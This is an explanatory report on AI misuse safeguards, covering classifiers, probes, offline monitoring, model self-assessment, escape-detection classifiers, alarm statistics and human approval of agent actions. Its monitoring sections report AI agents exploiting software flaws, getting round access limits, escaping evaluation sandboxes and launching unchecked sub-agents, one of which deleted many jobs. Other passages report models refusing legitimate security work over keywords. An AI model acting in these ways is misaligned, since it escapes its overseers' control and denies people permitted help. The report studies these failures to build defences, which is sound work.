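| Design | Computing cost, relative to the oldest design | Share of real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
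| Cheap classifier, then strong classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and strong classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The clearest gain is lower cost. The newest design adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the oldest added about as much as the 2025 filter did.

The gain in robustness is less certain. The newest design's rate is based on one vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts, so by chance alone the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand attempts, which is worse than the oldest design's measured rate. Outside experts did find universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version without a probe, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

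The refusal rates are also easy to misread. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from how the engineers trained and calibrated the classifiers. The final design refused more traffic than either of the two designs immediately before it.

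Google DeepMind also uses probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) found that simple probes trained on short prompts missed 88% to 99% of harmful requests in very long ones. One harmful sentence barely changes a score averaged over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Redesigning the probe to use the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens cut the miss rate to 3%. Training on long prompts also worked but was 22 times as expensive.

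The redesigned probe had nearly as low an error as a large general-purpose model prompted to act as a classifier. Its error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a combined measure that penalised false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. The probe was also more than 10,000 times cheaper. Using the two together gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost, although the margins of error overlap.

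DeepMind's combination differs from Anthropic's in that it relies on the probe alone when the probe's score is very low or very high, and calls Flash only for scores in between. This saves money on obvious attacks, but Flash never checks a harmless request that the probe scores very high.

### Choosing a type of filter

Anthropic and Google can train their own classifiers and read their models' activations. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model has fewer options. Its choice of filter depends mostly on how quickly it needs an answer and how often its rules change.

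| Type of filter | Cost and delay | What it can take into account | How to change what it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and pattern rules | Almost none | The wording of the text | Edit the rules |
| Small guard models | A separate model has to run, often for 30 to 90 milliseconds | The request, the answer or both, if training covered them | Usually by retraining on new examples |
| Prompted large models | The most expensive and usually the slowest | Long conversations and a detailed written policy | Edit the policy |
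| Probes | Almost none when the protected model is running anyway | What that model has read and written so far | Retrain, and retrain again when the model changes |

Word rules are still useful as one part of a filter. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a system for small models that run on a user's own device. The system immediately admits any request that matches a list of harmless patterns. It rejects any other request that triggers either a pattern rule or Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small model that detects jailbreaks and prompt injection. An operator can edit the patterns without retraining anything. But because the harmless list overrides the other checks, a careless entry lets through requests that those checks would have stopped.

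Guard models are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, which anyone can download. Guard models are quick if they return only a verdict. *RealGuard* (2026) measured 29 milliseconds for a model with 1 billion parameters and 68 milliseconds for one with 8 billion. Generating a written explanation with RealGuard's own method added 218 to 245 milliseconds. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports 50 to 90 milliseconds for guard models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on an older graphics card, and 4 milliseconds for a probe that reuses the protected model's computation.

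A smaller guard model can be more accurate than a larger one. In *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026), the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 detected 76% of threats and the 8-billion-parameter version detected 33%, with almost the same delay. The test used one simple question for every model, which may have suited some better than others. A company choosing a guard model should try several on its own traffic.

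Changing what a guard model blocks is usually slow. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that a traditional classifier has no access to the policy it is supposed to enforce. It infers the policy from thousands of labelled examples, so a new policy requires new labels and retraining. Each time gpt-oss-safeguard runs, it instead takes a written policy along with the content to judge, and returns a decision with its reasoning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* says this approach suits situations including new or changing harms, a shortage of examples, and cases where speed matters less than an explanation.

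Prompted models are more flexible than trained classifiers but less accurate. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports OpenAI's finding that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. Anthropic had found much the same in 2025, when its trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, refused less traffic and cost less than a larger Claude model instructed to do the same job. A prompted model is therefore a sensible way to respond to a new kind of harm in the first weeks, while the developer gathers examples to train a cheaper classifier.

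The price of a prompted check depends on how much the model has to write. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) measured an average of $0.003 per case for a single prompt that checks an agent's behaviour, and $0.011 for a more thorough, multi-step method. At those rates, a service that checks a million cases a day would pay $3,000 a day for the single prompt and $11,000 for the multi-step method.

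In the autumn of 2026, several companies, including Perplexity and Cloudflare, released "decision models", a cheaper alternative that returns a score or a choice instead of prose. OpenAI advertises its version, in beta since 6 October, as ten times faster than its usual interface. Saha (2026) warns in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that many people leave the threshold at its default of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. The warning is about grading AI outputs, but it applies equally to blocking them.

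Few filters cost less to run than probes, and some evidence suggests that probes are also accurate. In preliminary tests, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that they outperformed both small guard models and larger prompted models such as GPT-4o mini. However, the prompted models were old and fairly weak, and DeepMind's comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly favoured the prompted model. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out that probes need access to the internals of the model they protect, so a company that rents a closed model over the internet cannot add one. A probe also cannot reject a request before the model has processed it.

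*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a free library that companies can use to add probes to models they run themselves. The library can run a probe in one of two ways. A probe in the path of the answer can stop it before the next token, but it delays every answer slightly. A probe running alongside adds no delay, but the user may already have read the harmful text by the time the probe flags it. The operator also has to decide what happens when a probe in the path takes too long. Letting the answer continue keeps the service running but leaves it unprotected. Stopping the answer is safer where a single undetected harmful answer could do great damage.

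### How filters fail

The most visible failure is blocking a field's ordinary vocabulary. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that filters still reacted to terms like "bomb" and "Nazi party" in harmless contexts such as historical discussions. Fable 5's biology filter became a running joke for this. Constantin reports that even after Anthropic had loosened the filter, one user quipped that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

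Models, like filters, can react to particular words even when a request is legitimate. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) studied how models responded to requests, all legitimate, from a competition in defending computer networks. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of equivalent requests without them.

Ordinary test sets can hide this problem. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* compared guard models at thresholds that allowed each to flag 1% of harmless requests. ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful requests when the harmless ones were everyday requests, but only 15% to 31% when the harmless ones sounded dangerous, because staying within the 1% limit then required a more lenient threshold. Another guard model, WildGuard, caught at least 97.5% in every comparison, so a guard model can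 learn to distinguish harmful requests from those that only sound dangerous. A developer that tests only on everyday requests will not find out whether its own model has learned to do this.

Filters also tend to work less well outside English. Developers now advertise guard models as covering as many as 119 languages, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that much of the models' training data is machine-translated English. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test built around African languages and cultures, found that every family of models scored highest in English, so English scores overstate how well the models protect other users. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), a guard model called Qwen Guard agreed with human judges on all 50 test cases in Korean but on only 70% of those in Swahili. The human judges read Korean translations of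 the answers, so translation errors may account for part of the gap.

Training a filter on the languages it will handle helps, but doesn't remove the gap between English and other languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) trained a guard model with 270 million parameters on English and African-language examples and judged it a promising alternative to far larger models where computing power is scarce, but the model still did better in English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard model that anyone can download, tracks false positives and misses separately for each language. This is useful because a filter that blocks harmless Swahili needs a different fix from one that lets harmful Swahili through.

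The pattern is less consistent for models' own refusals. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. A developer therefore cannot assume that a filter and the model behind it are weak in the same languages.

Some harm is visible only in context. *GLiGuard* (2026) examined requests labelled harmful that its guard model had passed as safe. Some implied harm without using alarming words, such as requests for persuasive misinformation that read like ordinary writing tasks. Many of the apparent mistakes were debatable, because the guard's verdict was at least as reasonable as the human label. This uncertainty about labels affects every miss rate in the field.

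Harm that builds up over several messages is even harder to detect. DeepMind's redesigned probe missed about 26% of attacks that developed over a conversation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about 14%. Giving a filter more context often helps, as it did with Anthropic's exchange classifier. In Zhou and colleagues' system, the final check normally receives the documents the model used to write its answer. Without them, the share of correct decisions about whether to release an answer fell from 96.0% to 69.5%.

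Finally, a filter can go out of date when the model behind it changes. A probe is most vulnerable because its weights are fitted to one model's activations, and a new version may represent the same ideas with different activations. A separate classifier still runs after the change, so the problem is easier to overlook. It was trained on examples of older models' writing, and a more capable model may give dangerous help that those examples didn't cover.

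Developers usually retrain a filter that stops working on a new model, which is much easier if they have kept their written rules and their method of generating examples. Sharma and colleagues note that the same labelled examples can train different kinds of filter, including probes. A developer can then build and test a replacement before the new model goes on sale, instead of waiting for users to discover where the old filter fails.

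## Monitoring behaviour across conversations and agent runs

A filter checks a single exchange, usually within a fraction of a second because the user is waiting for the answer. Monitoring that reviews records afterwards can take longer and consider whatever else the same user or agent has done. This matters because, as Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains, the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. A developer that checks each interaction separately and then discards it can't compare it with later ones.

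The extra time also allows for slower, stronger models. A check that takes half a minute would make a chat too slow, but it can run overnight without delaying the user. Mistaken flags do less damage too, because they take up a reviewer's time instead of interrupting the user's work.

Monitoring can also reveal harms that nobody thought to list. A trained classifier detects the categories in its examples, but a developer can also group conversations by similarity without first deciding which are dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) describes Clio, an Anthropic tool that does this by extracting features such as the topic and the number of messages from each conversation. If hundreds of new accounts suddenly hold nearly identical conversations, someone should probably review them, even if no rule covers the subject.

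### From record to response

Monitoring depends on having a record. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant only for internal use switched off the blocking of harmful biological content for people who worked on Anthropic's models through outside vendors. The setting also switched off the logging of flagged conversations, so none of them reached a reviewer. Anthropic could investigate later only because it still had the raw transcripts. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people sent in the affected period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

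The next step is scoring, for which Anthropic runs several classifiers at once on live conversations, each detecting a particular kind of harm. A monitor can also use scores too low to trigger a filter, since ten borderline scores from the same account in a day may be significant even though a single one means little.

Grouping the scores by account or task makes rare harm easier to find. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations and an ordinary account has 20 conversations a day. If the errors are independent, only about one harmless account in 1,000 will get three or more flags in a day. An account with five harmful conversations, each with a 78% chance of being caught, will get at least three flags about 93% of the time. Requiring three flags therefore excludes nearly all harmless accounts while still catching most accounts like this one.

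Harmless accounts can accumulate many false flags. A malware analyst will repeatedly trigger the same classifier for the same harmless reason, and a company that sends 10,000 harmless requests a day will get about 100 false flags by chance if the false-positive rate is 1%. A useful monitor has to compare an account's flags with its traffic volume and known line of work.

Reviewers then need to prioritise cases. A sensible ranking considers both the severity and the likelihood of harm, so that an uncertain case involving a pathogen comes before a clear case of spam. The response depends on what the reviewers find. The Associated Press (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked all the malicious activity described in its September threat report and shared information with governments and other companies.

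Developers can also use confirmed cases to improve the safeguards that missed them, for example by adding the cases to a filter's training examples. Anthropic also uses flagged outputs to adjust the reward models that guide training and the standing instructions given to its deployed models.

### A model that rates its own conversations

Running a strong classifier over every conversation is expensive, mostly because it has to read each one from the beginning. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid this. After each answer, software adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation so far. Claude records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

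Self-assessment takes little computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. While a model answers, it keeps its intermediate results in a temporary store called the KV cache, so it needs to process only the new instruction and write a few tokens. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation on real traffic. Anthropic's probe-based filter adds even less, but it produces only a score.

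To train Claude for the task, the engineers had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and write example assessments for Claude to imitate. They counted errors only in the assessment, not the conversation before it, so that Claude would learn to recognise harmful answers without learning to write them. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and receives rewards for good results. Claude earned rewards for using the right format, spotting violations, choosing the right category and subcategory, reporting correctly whether it had refused, and giving a priority close to the stronger model's.

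Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment with Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. More capable models did better. 凤凰网 reports that in a comparison of four model sizes, the flagged share rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest at the same false-positive rate. The method therefore needs a capable model, though it should improve as models do.

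These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes. Suppose 1,000 conversations are truly harmful and the stronger classifier finds 900 of them. Self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 702. It might also flag all of the remaining 100, or none of them, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from 70% to 80%. The lower end is more likely if both classifiers miss the same kinds of conversation, which is a real risk when one Claude model learned the task from another. The 1% is also uncertain, because a harmful conversation that only self-assessment flagged would count as a false positive.

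The results were more encouraging when the engineers repeated the training without any examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud. Claude still flagged nearly as many of these cases as before, including at least 80% of the fraud cases. This suggests that Claude applies a general understanding of harm, although the testers still knew which harms to look for.

Self-assessment has also found cases that other safeguards missed. According to 凤凰网, a single business customer was responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026, self-assessment led investigators to a group that used Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. It has also flagged agents that acted without their users' authorisation.

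### Whether a misled model can judge itself

In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, software engineer Andrew O'Shei (2026) objects to having a model monitor itself. O'Shei concedes that a small separate classifier understands less, but argues that it is isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate. With self-assessment, a model that has just fallen for a deception has to recognise it a moment later.

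However, answering a request and assessing it are different tasks, and a model can fail at one and succeed at the other. 凤凰网's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝：你聊的每句话，它都在后台悄悄举报* (2026) describes an example that Anthropic published. Claude wrote ransomware for a user, then labelled the conversation as ransomware, noted that it had not refused and gave it the highest priority, 10. It gave a 5 to another request, which it had refused. Distinguishing refused requests from fulfilled ones is useful for ranking, since a refused request has usually done less harm.

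One published example doesn't show how often this happens. A test of self-assessment as a real-time filter adds support for the objection. 凤凰网 reports that the filter lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because people who can see each block can adapt to it. Anthropic therefore uses self-assessment offline, where attackers can't immediately tell that they've been flagged. Every night a program groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to the safety team.

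The objection is strongest when the model itself is the source of the harm. A model that would deceive its user could also give a false assessment, so self-assessment offers little protection against deliberate misbehaviour. Containment is supposed to work even if the model behaves badly, and self-assessment only partly meets that standard. O'Shei recommends combining it with fixed limits that the model's arguments cannot change. A separate classifier, preferably one with different training, would also give some protection against shared errors.

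### Monitoring a developer's own agents

Developers face that problem when they use their own agents for research and programming. Employees at an AI company seldom try to misuse the model, so monitoring focuses mainly on what the agent does with its access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several kinds of unintended behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal.

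Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) separates offline monitoring of internal use from measures that can block an action, such as sandboxes, classifiers and reviews of proposed code changes. It also describes an incident that neither kind of safeguard caught. Outdated instructions led an agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and the monitoring system did not cover these agents either. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

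In this incident, as in the contractor case, the activity that had lost its blocking safeguard had also lost its monitoring. A high coverage figure can hide such gaps. If a developer monitors 95% of its agents' runs, the other 5% may well include the oldest and least carefully configured ones. The developer can look for gaps by checking whether every job its agents have started appears in the monitoring records.

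Anthropic says new blocking controls would very likely have prevented the deletion, but at the time of the report, offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had extended this monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use by the end of August.

The larger gap was in evaluations, where Anthropic tests models under demanding conditions. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but otherwise automated reviewers usually read only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Sampling measures common behaviour well but often misses rare events. If four runs in a large collection have gone wrong and the developer reads a random tenth of the collection, it has only about a 34% chance of seeing at least one of the four.

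Reading every transcript in a chosen group can still miss incidents if the group is incomplete. After the evaluation incidents of 2026, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an AI agent had searched for the relevant transcripts and missed a set that contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9%, to Claude for closer review. The closer review found the same four incidents and no others as serious, but it could only find incidents in the transcripts that the first scan had passed on.

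Outsiders have had little chance to check how well the internal system works. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the August report on misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied solely on the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Reviewers who have only the report can examine the company's reasoning but cannot rerun its monitors on the underlying records.

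### Stopping an escape as it happens

Anthropic learned of the evaluation incidents through offline monitoring, long after the models had entered other people's systems. It has since built a classifier that runs during the test and is designed to recognise when a model aggressively probes its sandbox, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier then blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

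Ending the task is severe, but it suits an evaluation because a developer can easily repeat a test after a false alarm, whereas a customer might lose hours of work. Blocking only the one action would let the model try again, and waiting for a person to decide would be slow when a company runs thousands of tests. The alert is still needed so that someone can find out whether the sandbox was faulty and whether other runs used the same fault.

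Offline checks remain useful alongside the classifier. Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of the sandbox to reach off-limits outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, without compromising any outside system. A person can correct these mistakes before a later model does more with them.

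If a model loses its reward during training whenever the classifier ends a task, it may learn to avoid detection rather than to stay inside the sandbox. Anthropic therefore modified the version of the classifier it uses in training to avoid encouraging evasion.

### Alarms with a known false-alarm rate

A monitor that checks an agent after every action has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions, and one flag is enough for an alarm, about 87% of harmless runs with 100 actions will trigger one. A monitor can avoid this by accumulating evidence over the run, for example with what statisticians call an e-process.

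Let p(x) be the probability of an observation x in a harmless run, and q(x) its probability in a harmful one. The evidence starts at 1, and after each action the monitor multiplies it by q(x)/p(x):

evidence after t actions = [q(x₁)/p(x₁)] × … × [q(xₜ)/p(xₜ)]

The monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 1/α, where α is the largest acceptable share of harmless runs that trigger a false alarm. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the probability of a quantity of this kind ever reaching 1/α in a harmless run is at most α, however long the run lasts. The monitor can therefore check the evidence after every action without raising its false-alarm rate above α.

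Suppose 2% of actions look suspicious in harmless runs and 20% do in harmful ones. A suspicious action multiplies the evidence by 0.20/0.02, or 10. An ordinary action multiplies it by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.816. With α at 1%, the alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 100.

| Action | Verdict | Multiply by | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 0.816 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Suspicious | 10 | 8.2 |
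| 3 | Ordinary | 0.816 | 6.7 |
| 4 | Ordinary | 0.816 | 5.4 |
| 5 | Suspicious | 10 | 54 |
| 6 | Ordinary | 0.816 | 44 |
| 7 | Suspicious | 10 | 444 |

The monitor raises the alarm at the seventh action. A single suspicious action can never trigger the alarm, because it can bring the evidence to at most 10.

This simple version is slow to detect a run that goes wrong late. After 50 ordinary actions the evidence has fallen to about 0.00004, and it would take seven suspicious actions in a row to reach 100. The monitor can restart the count at intervals, but each new count gives a harmless run another chance of a false alarm, so the 1% chance of a false alarm has to be divided among the counts.

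There is a simpler way to set an alarm with a known error rate. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a safety score from another model and raise an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. They set the threshold from n past conversations known to be harmless. If k of these would have triggered an alarm at some point, they choose the highest threshold for which

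(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 harmless conversations and α at 1%, k can be at most 9. The extra 1 allows for the next conversation, which might be a false alarm. With fewer than 99 examples, no threshold satisfies the formula, because even k = 0 gives a result above 1%. The rule counts alarms per conversation, so it accounts for repeated checks. Its guarantee holds on average over the sets of examples the developer might have collected. A stricter version makes the limit hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but usually needs more examples and catches less harm.

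Schirmer and colleagues compared the simple threshold with monitors that use an e-process. On maths problems, the threshold raised the alarm about halfway through a wrong solution. The e-process monitors caught more wrong solutions, but much later. One of them exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate in two settings, which can happen when a monitor has to estimate p and q from data.

The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of rule. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful answers in one collection when they used a classifier trained for the task, but less than 80% in another when they used Llama Guard, a general-purpose guard model. When the researchers replaced a dedicated checking model with the answering model's own confidence, which takes almost no computation to read, the share of errors caught at a 30% false-alarm rate fell from over 90% to about half.

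Guaranteeing a monitor's false-alarm rate does not limit how much harm it misses. The guarantee also holds only if future harmless traffic resembles the examples used to set the threshold. A new product or group of customers can change that traffic within days, and the developer then has to set the threshold again. Even when the guarantee holds, most alarms will be false if harm is rare.

### Written reasoning as evidence

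Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can use it to interpret their actions. When an agent deletes the wrong files, its reasoning may show whether it misread a name or knew the files belonged to someone else, which the command alone would not reveal. Anthropic asks organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced safeguards to monitor the model's reasoning as well as its actions and network activity.

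A model's written reasoning may leave out what led to its action. Training can make this worse if developers reward or penalise the reasoning itself, because the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while behaving as before. Anthropic tries to avoid such training for this reason, but in spring 2026 it found that configuration errors had introduced it into a fraction of training runs. It froze changes to its training environments for about a month, partly to fix this.

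An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor when the agent isn't hiding anything. In Anthropic's evaluation incidents, the models had been told that they were in a simulation. The company's preliminary investigation suggests that they may have interpreted signs of the real internet in ways that let them keep believing this. A monitor looking for bad intentions could have found none in that reasoning. Innocent reasoning is therefore a weak reason to trust an agent, even though a harmful plan in its reasoning is a good reason to stop it.

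### Who keeps the records

Comparing conversations over time requires somebody to store them. Many banks, hospitals and law firms had insisted on zero data retention. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that under this arrangement the provider analyses prompts and responses and then discards them. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 ended the arrangement for its most capable models. Anthropic notes that the rule changed nothing for people on consumer plans, because the company already kept their conversations.

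Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as an alternative for these customers, who can store the records themselves and have their own staff review any flags. The company developed it with more than 100 customers, and Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that it entered public beta in November. The customer can control the encryption keys and access rules, while Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of the stored traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen login credentials. Customers can choose their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review separately.

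The arrangement changes who holds the data and which people may read it, but the monitoring continues. As The Stack points out, customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can examine, and OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month earlier. Customers also have to respond to the alerts.

Self-assessment caused a different privacy complaint. It had been running since June, and 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic publicised it in October, many users objected that Claude was informing on them. One wrote that users should decide for themselves what is ethical. Self-assessment does not change the answer, so it does not make the product less reliable, unlike the hidden weakening of Fable 5's answers on AI research. But a mistaken flag can lead a stranger to read a private conversation, and the user, who cannot see the mistake, has no chance to correct it.

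Sending flags to the customer avoids that intrusion for businesses, and works well when the customer is the victim, as with stolen credentials. It offers less protection if the people who receive the flags are responsible for the misuse. Anthropic may also get less feedback for improving the monitor, because a bank whose staff dismiss a false alarm has no particular reason to report it.

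## Using human approval for consequential actions

Offline monitoring comes too late to stop irreversible actions, so developers often require an agent to get a person's approval before taking them. Whether this prevents any harm depends on how the developer sets up the approval.

### What an approval needs

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) warns that a person whose only job is to confirm a predetermined decision gives "a veneer of human oversight" to an automated process. The paper argues that anyone who relies on human approval should have to explain why that approval is enough for the risk involved.

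A person approving an action has to understand it. When Claude Code launched, the agent could read files freely but needed permission to change them, run shell commands or use the network. Anthropic considered this workable because most users were developers who could read such commands. It did not expect users of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, to understand them, so it runs that agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user has chosen.

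The person also needs time to decide and the authority to refuse. A car's fuel-injection system adjusts itself far too quickly for anyone to approve each change. An employer can create the same problem by setting an employee a target of 200 approvals an hour, even if the employee has a "refuse" button.

Even an expert with plenty of time can't judge consequences that the approval request doesn't show. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that Claude Code's classifier let through, both exactly what the user had requested. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other ran a database update that also deleted three tables. The paper's alternative, CAPER, first runs each command in a sandbox and reports what changed, which gave enough evidence to block both. A model read the reports in the tests, but their length would suit a person too, with a median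 of 0.9 kilobytes compared with 62.5 for the full record. The median decision took about three seconds with or without a report. A sandbox can show only the effects inside it, so it won't show what happens after an email reaches a customer.

Finally, approval requests have to be rare enough for the person to keep reading them. Anthropic noticed approval fatigue within weeks of launching Claude Code. It then added a sandbox in which the agent could work largely without interruption, and permission prompts fell by 84%.

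### Actions, plans and interruptions

An agent can request approval for each action, request it once for a whole plan, or work while a person watches and can interrupt. Claude Code supports all three.

Approving each action separately lets a person decide just before it runs, with the exact command on the screen. But reviewing the work in such small pieces makes its overall effect hard to see. A person could find each of thirty commands reasonable without noticing that together they copy customer records to the wrong server.

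In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, and normally can't edit the code until the user approves it. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that the user can rewrite the plan, send the agent back to improve it, or approve it. After approving, the user can review each edit or leave the rest to automatic checks. A plan is easier to judge than a string of commands because it describes the whole task in ordinary language. But it is written before the work is done, so it may leave out details that matter. A user may approve "Delete unused branches", for example, and the agent may then list a branch that is still in use. Approving a plan should therefore not count as approving every irreversible step in it.

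Watching an agent work takes less of the user's time than approving each action. Anthropic's usage data show that experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt it more often while it works. Manheim and Homewood discuss this arrangement, known as a "human on the loop", using the example of pilots supervising an autopilot. It depends on the person noticing a problem and stopping it before the harm is done. A programmer can interrupt an agent that is rewriting the wrong function, but a deletion may take less than a second. Watching also becomes harder when one person has several agents running at once.

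### How often people refuse a dangerous command

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that "auto mode", in which a classifier replaces most approval prompts, would become the default in Claude Code, and published a study in support. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a coding environment made for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

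Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

Fatigue can explain only part of this result, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. The later decline may also overstate the effect of fatigue, because testers who approve everything without reading get through prompts quickly and may have been over-represented among those who reached 50 prompts.

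The artificial setting probably made refusals less common. The testers had no project of their own to lose, could reasonably assume that a test environment was disposable, and did not know which files mattered as an owner would. An engineer working on a live database has more reason to be careful, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often such an engineer would refuse. But the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew about the evaluation, and an obvious danger should have been easier to catch than a subtle one.

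Anthropic's account does not include the classifier's false-positive rate for the harmless commands in the same sessions. The comparison with the classifier is incomplete without that rate, because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells agents that can work for hours unattended, and it reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The company built the classifier, commissioned the study and decided what to publish. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide to dismiss for that reason, but an outside study with subtler commands, or with engineers working on their own systems, might find a much narrower one. The software developer Simon Willison accepted that constant approval clicks do not lead to safe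 behaviour, but he pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about prompt injection.

### What users do in practice

Data from real use avoid an artificial setting but are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from roughly 93% earlier. That rate could reflect carelessness, but a perfectly careful person would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless.

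Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are more informative. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. These users had stopped supervising individual commands, so the 97% figure excludes their decisions.

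People treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those they receive, which suggests that they read them. This doesn't show that they catch dangerous plans, because rejecting a plan is also the usual way to ask for a better one. A user may reject two clumsy plans before approving a third, even if all three are harmless.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. For example, people who maintain critical systems have more reason to keep manual approval, and their agents can do more damage.

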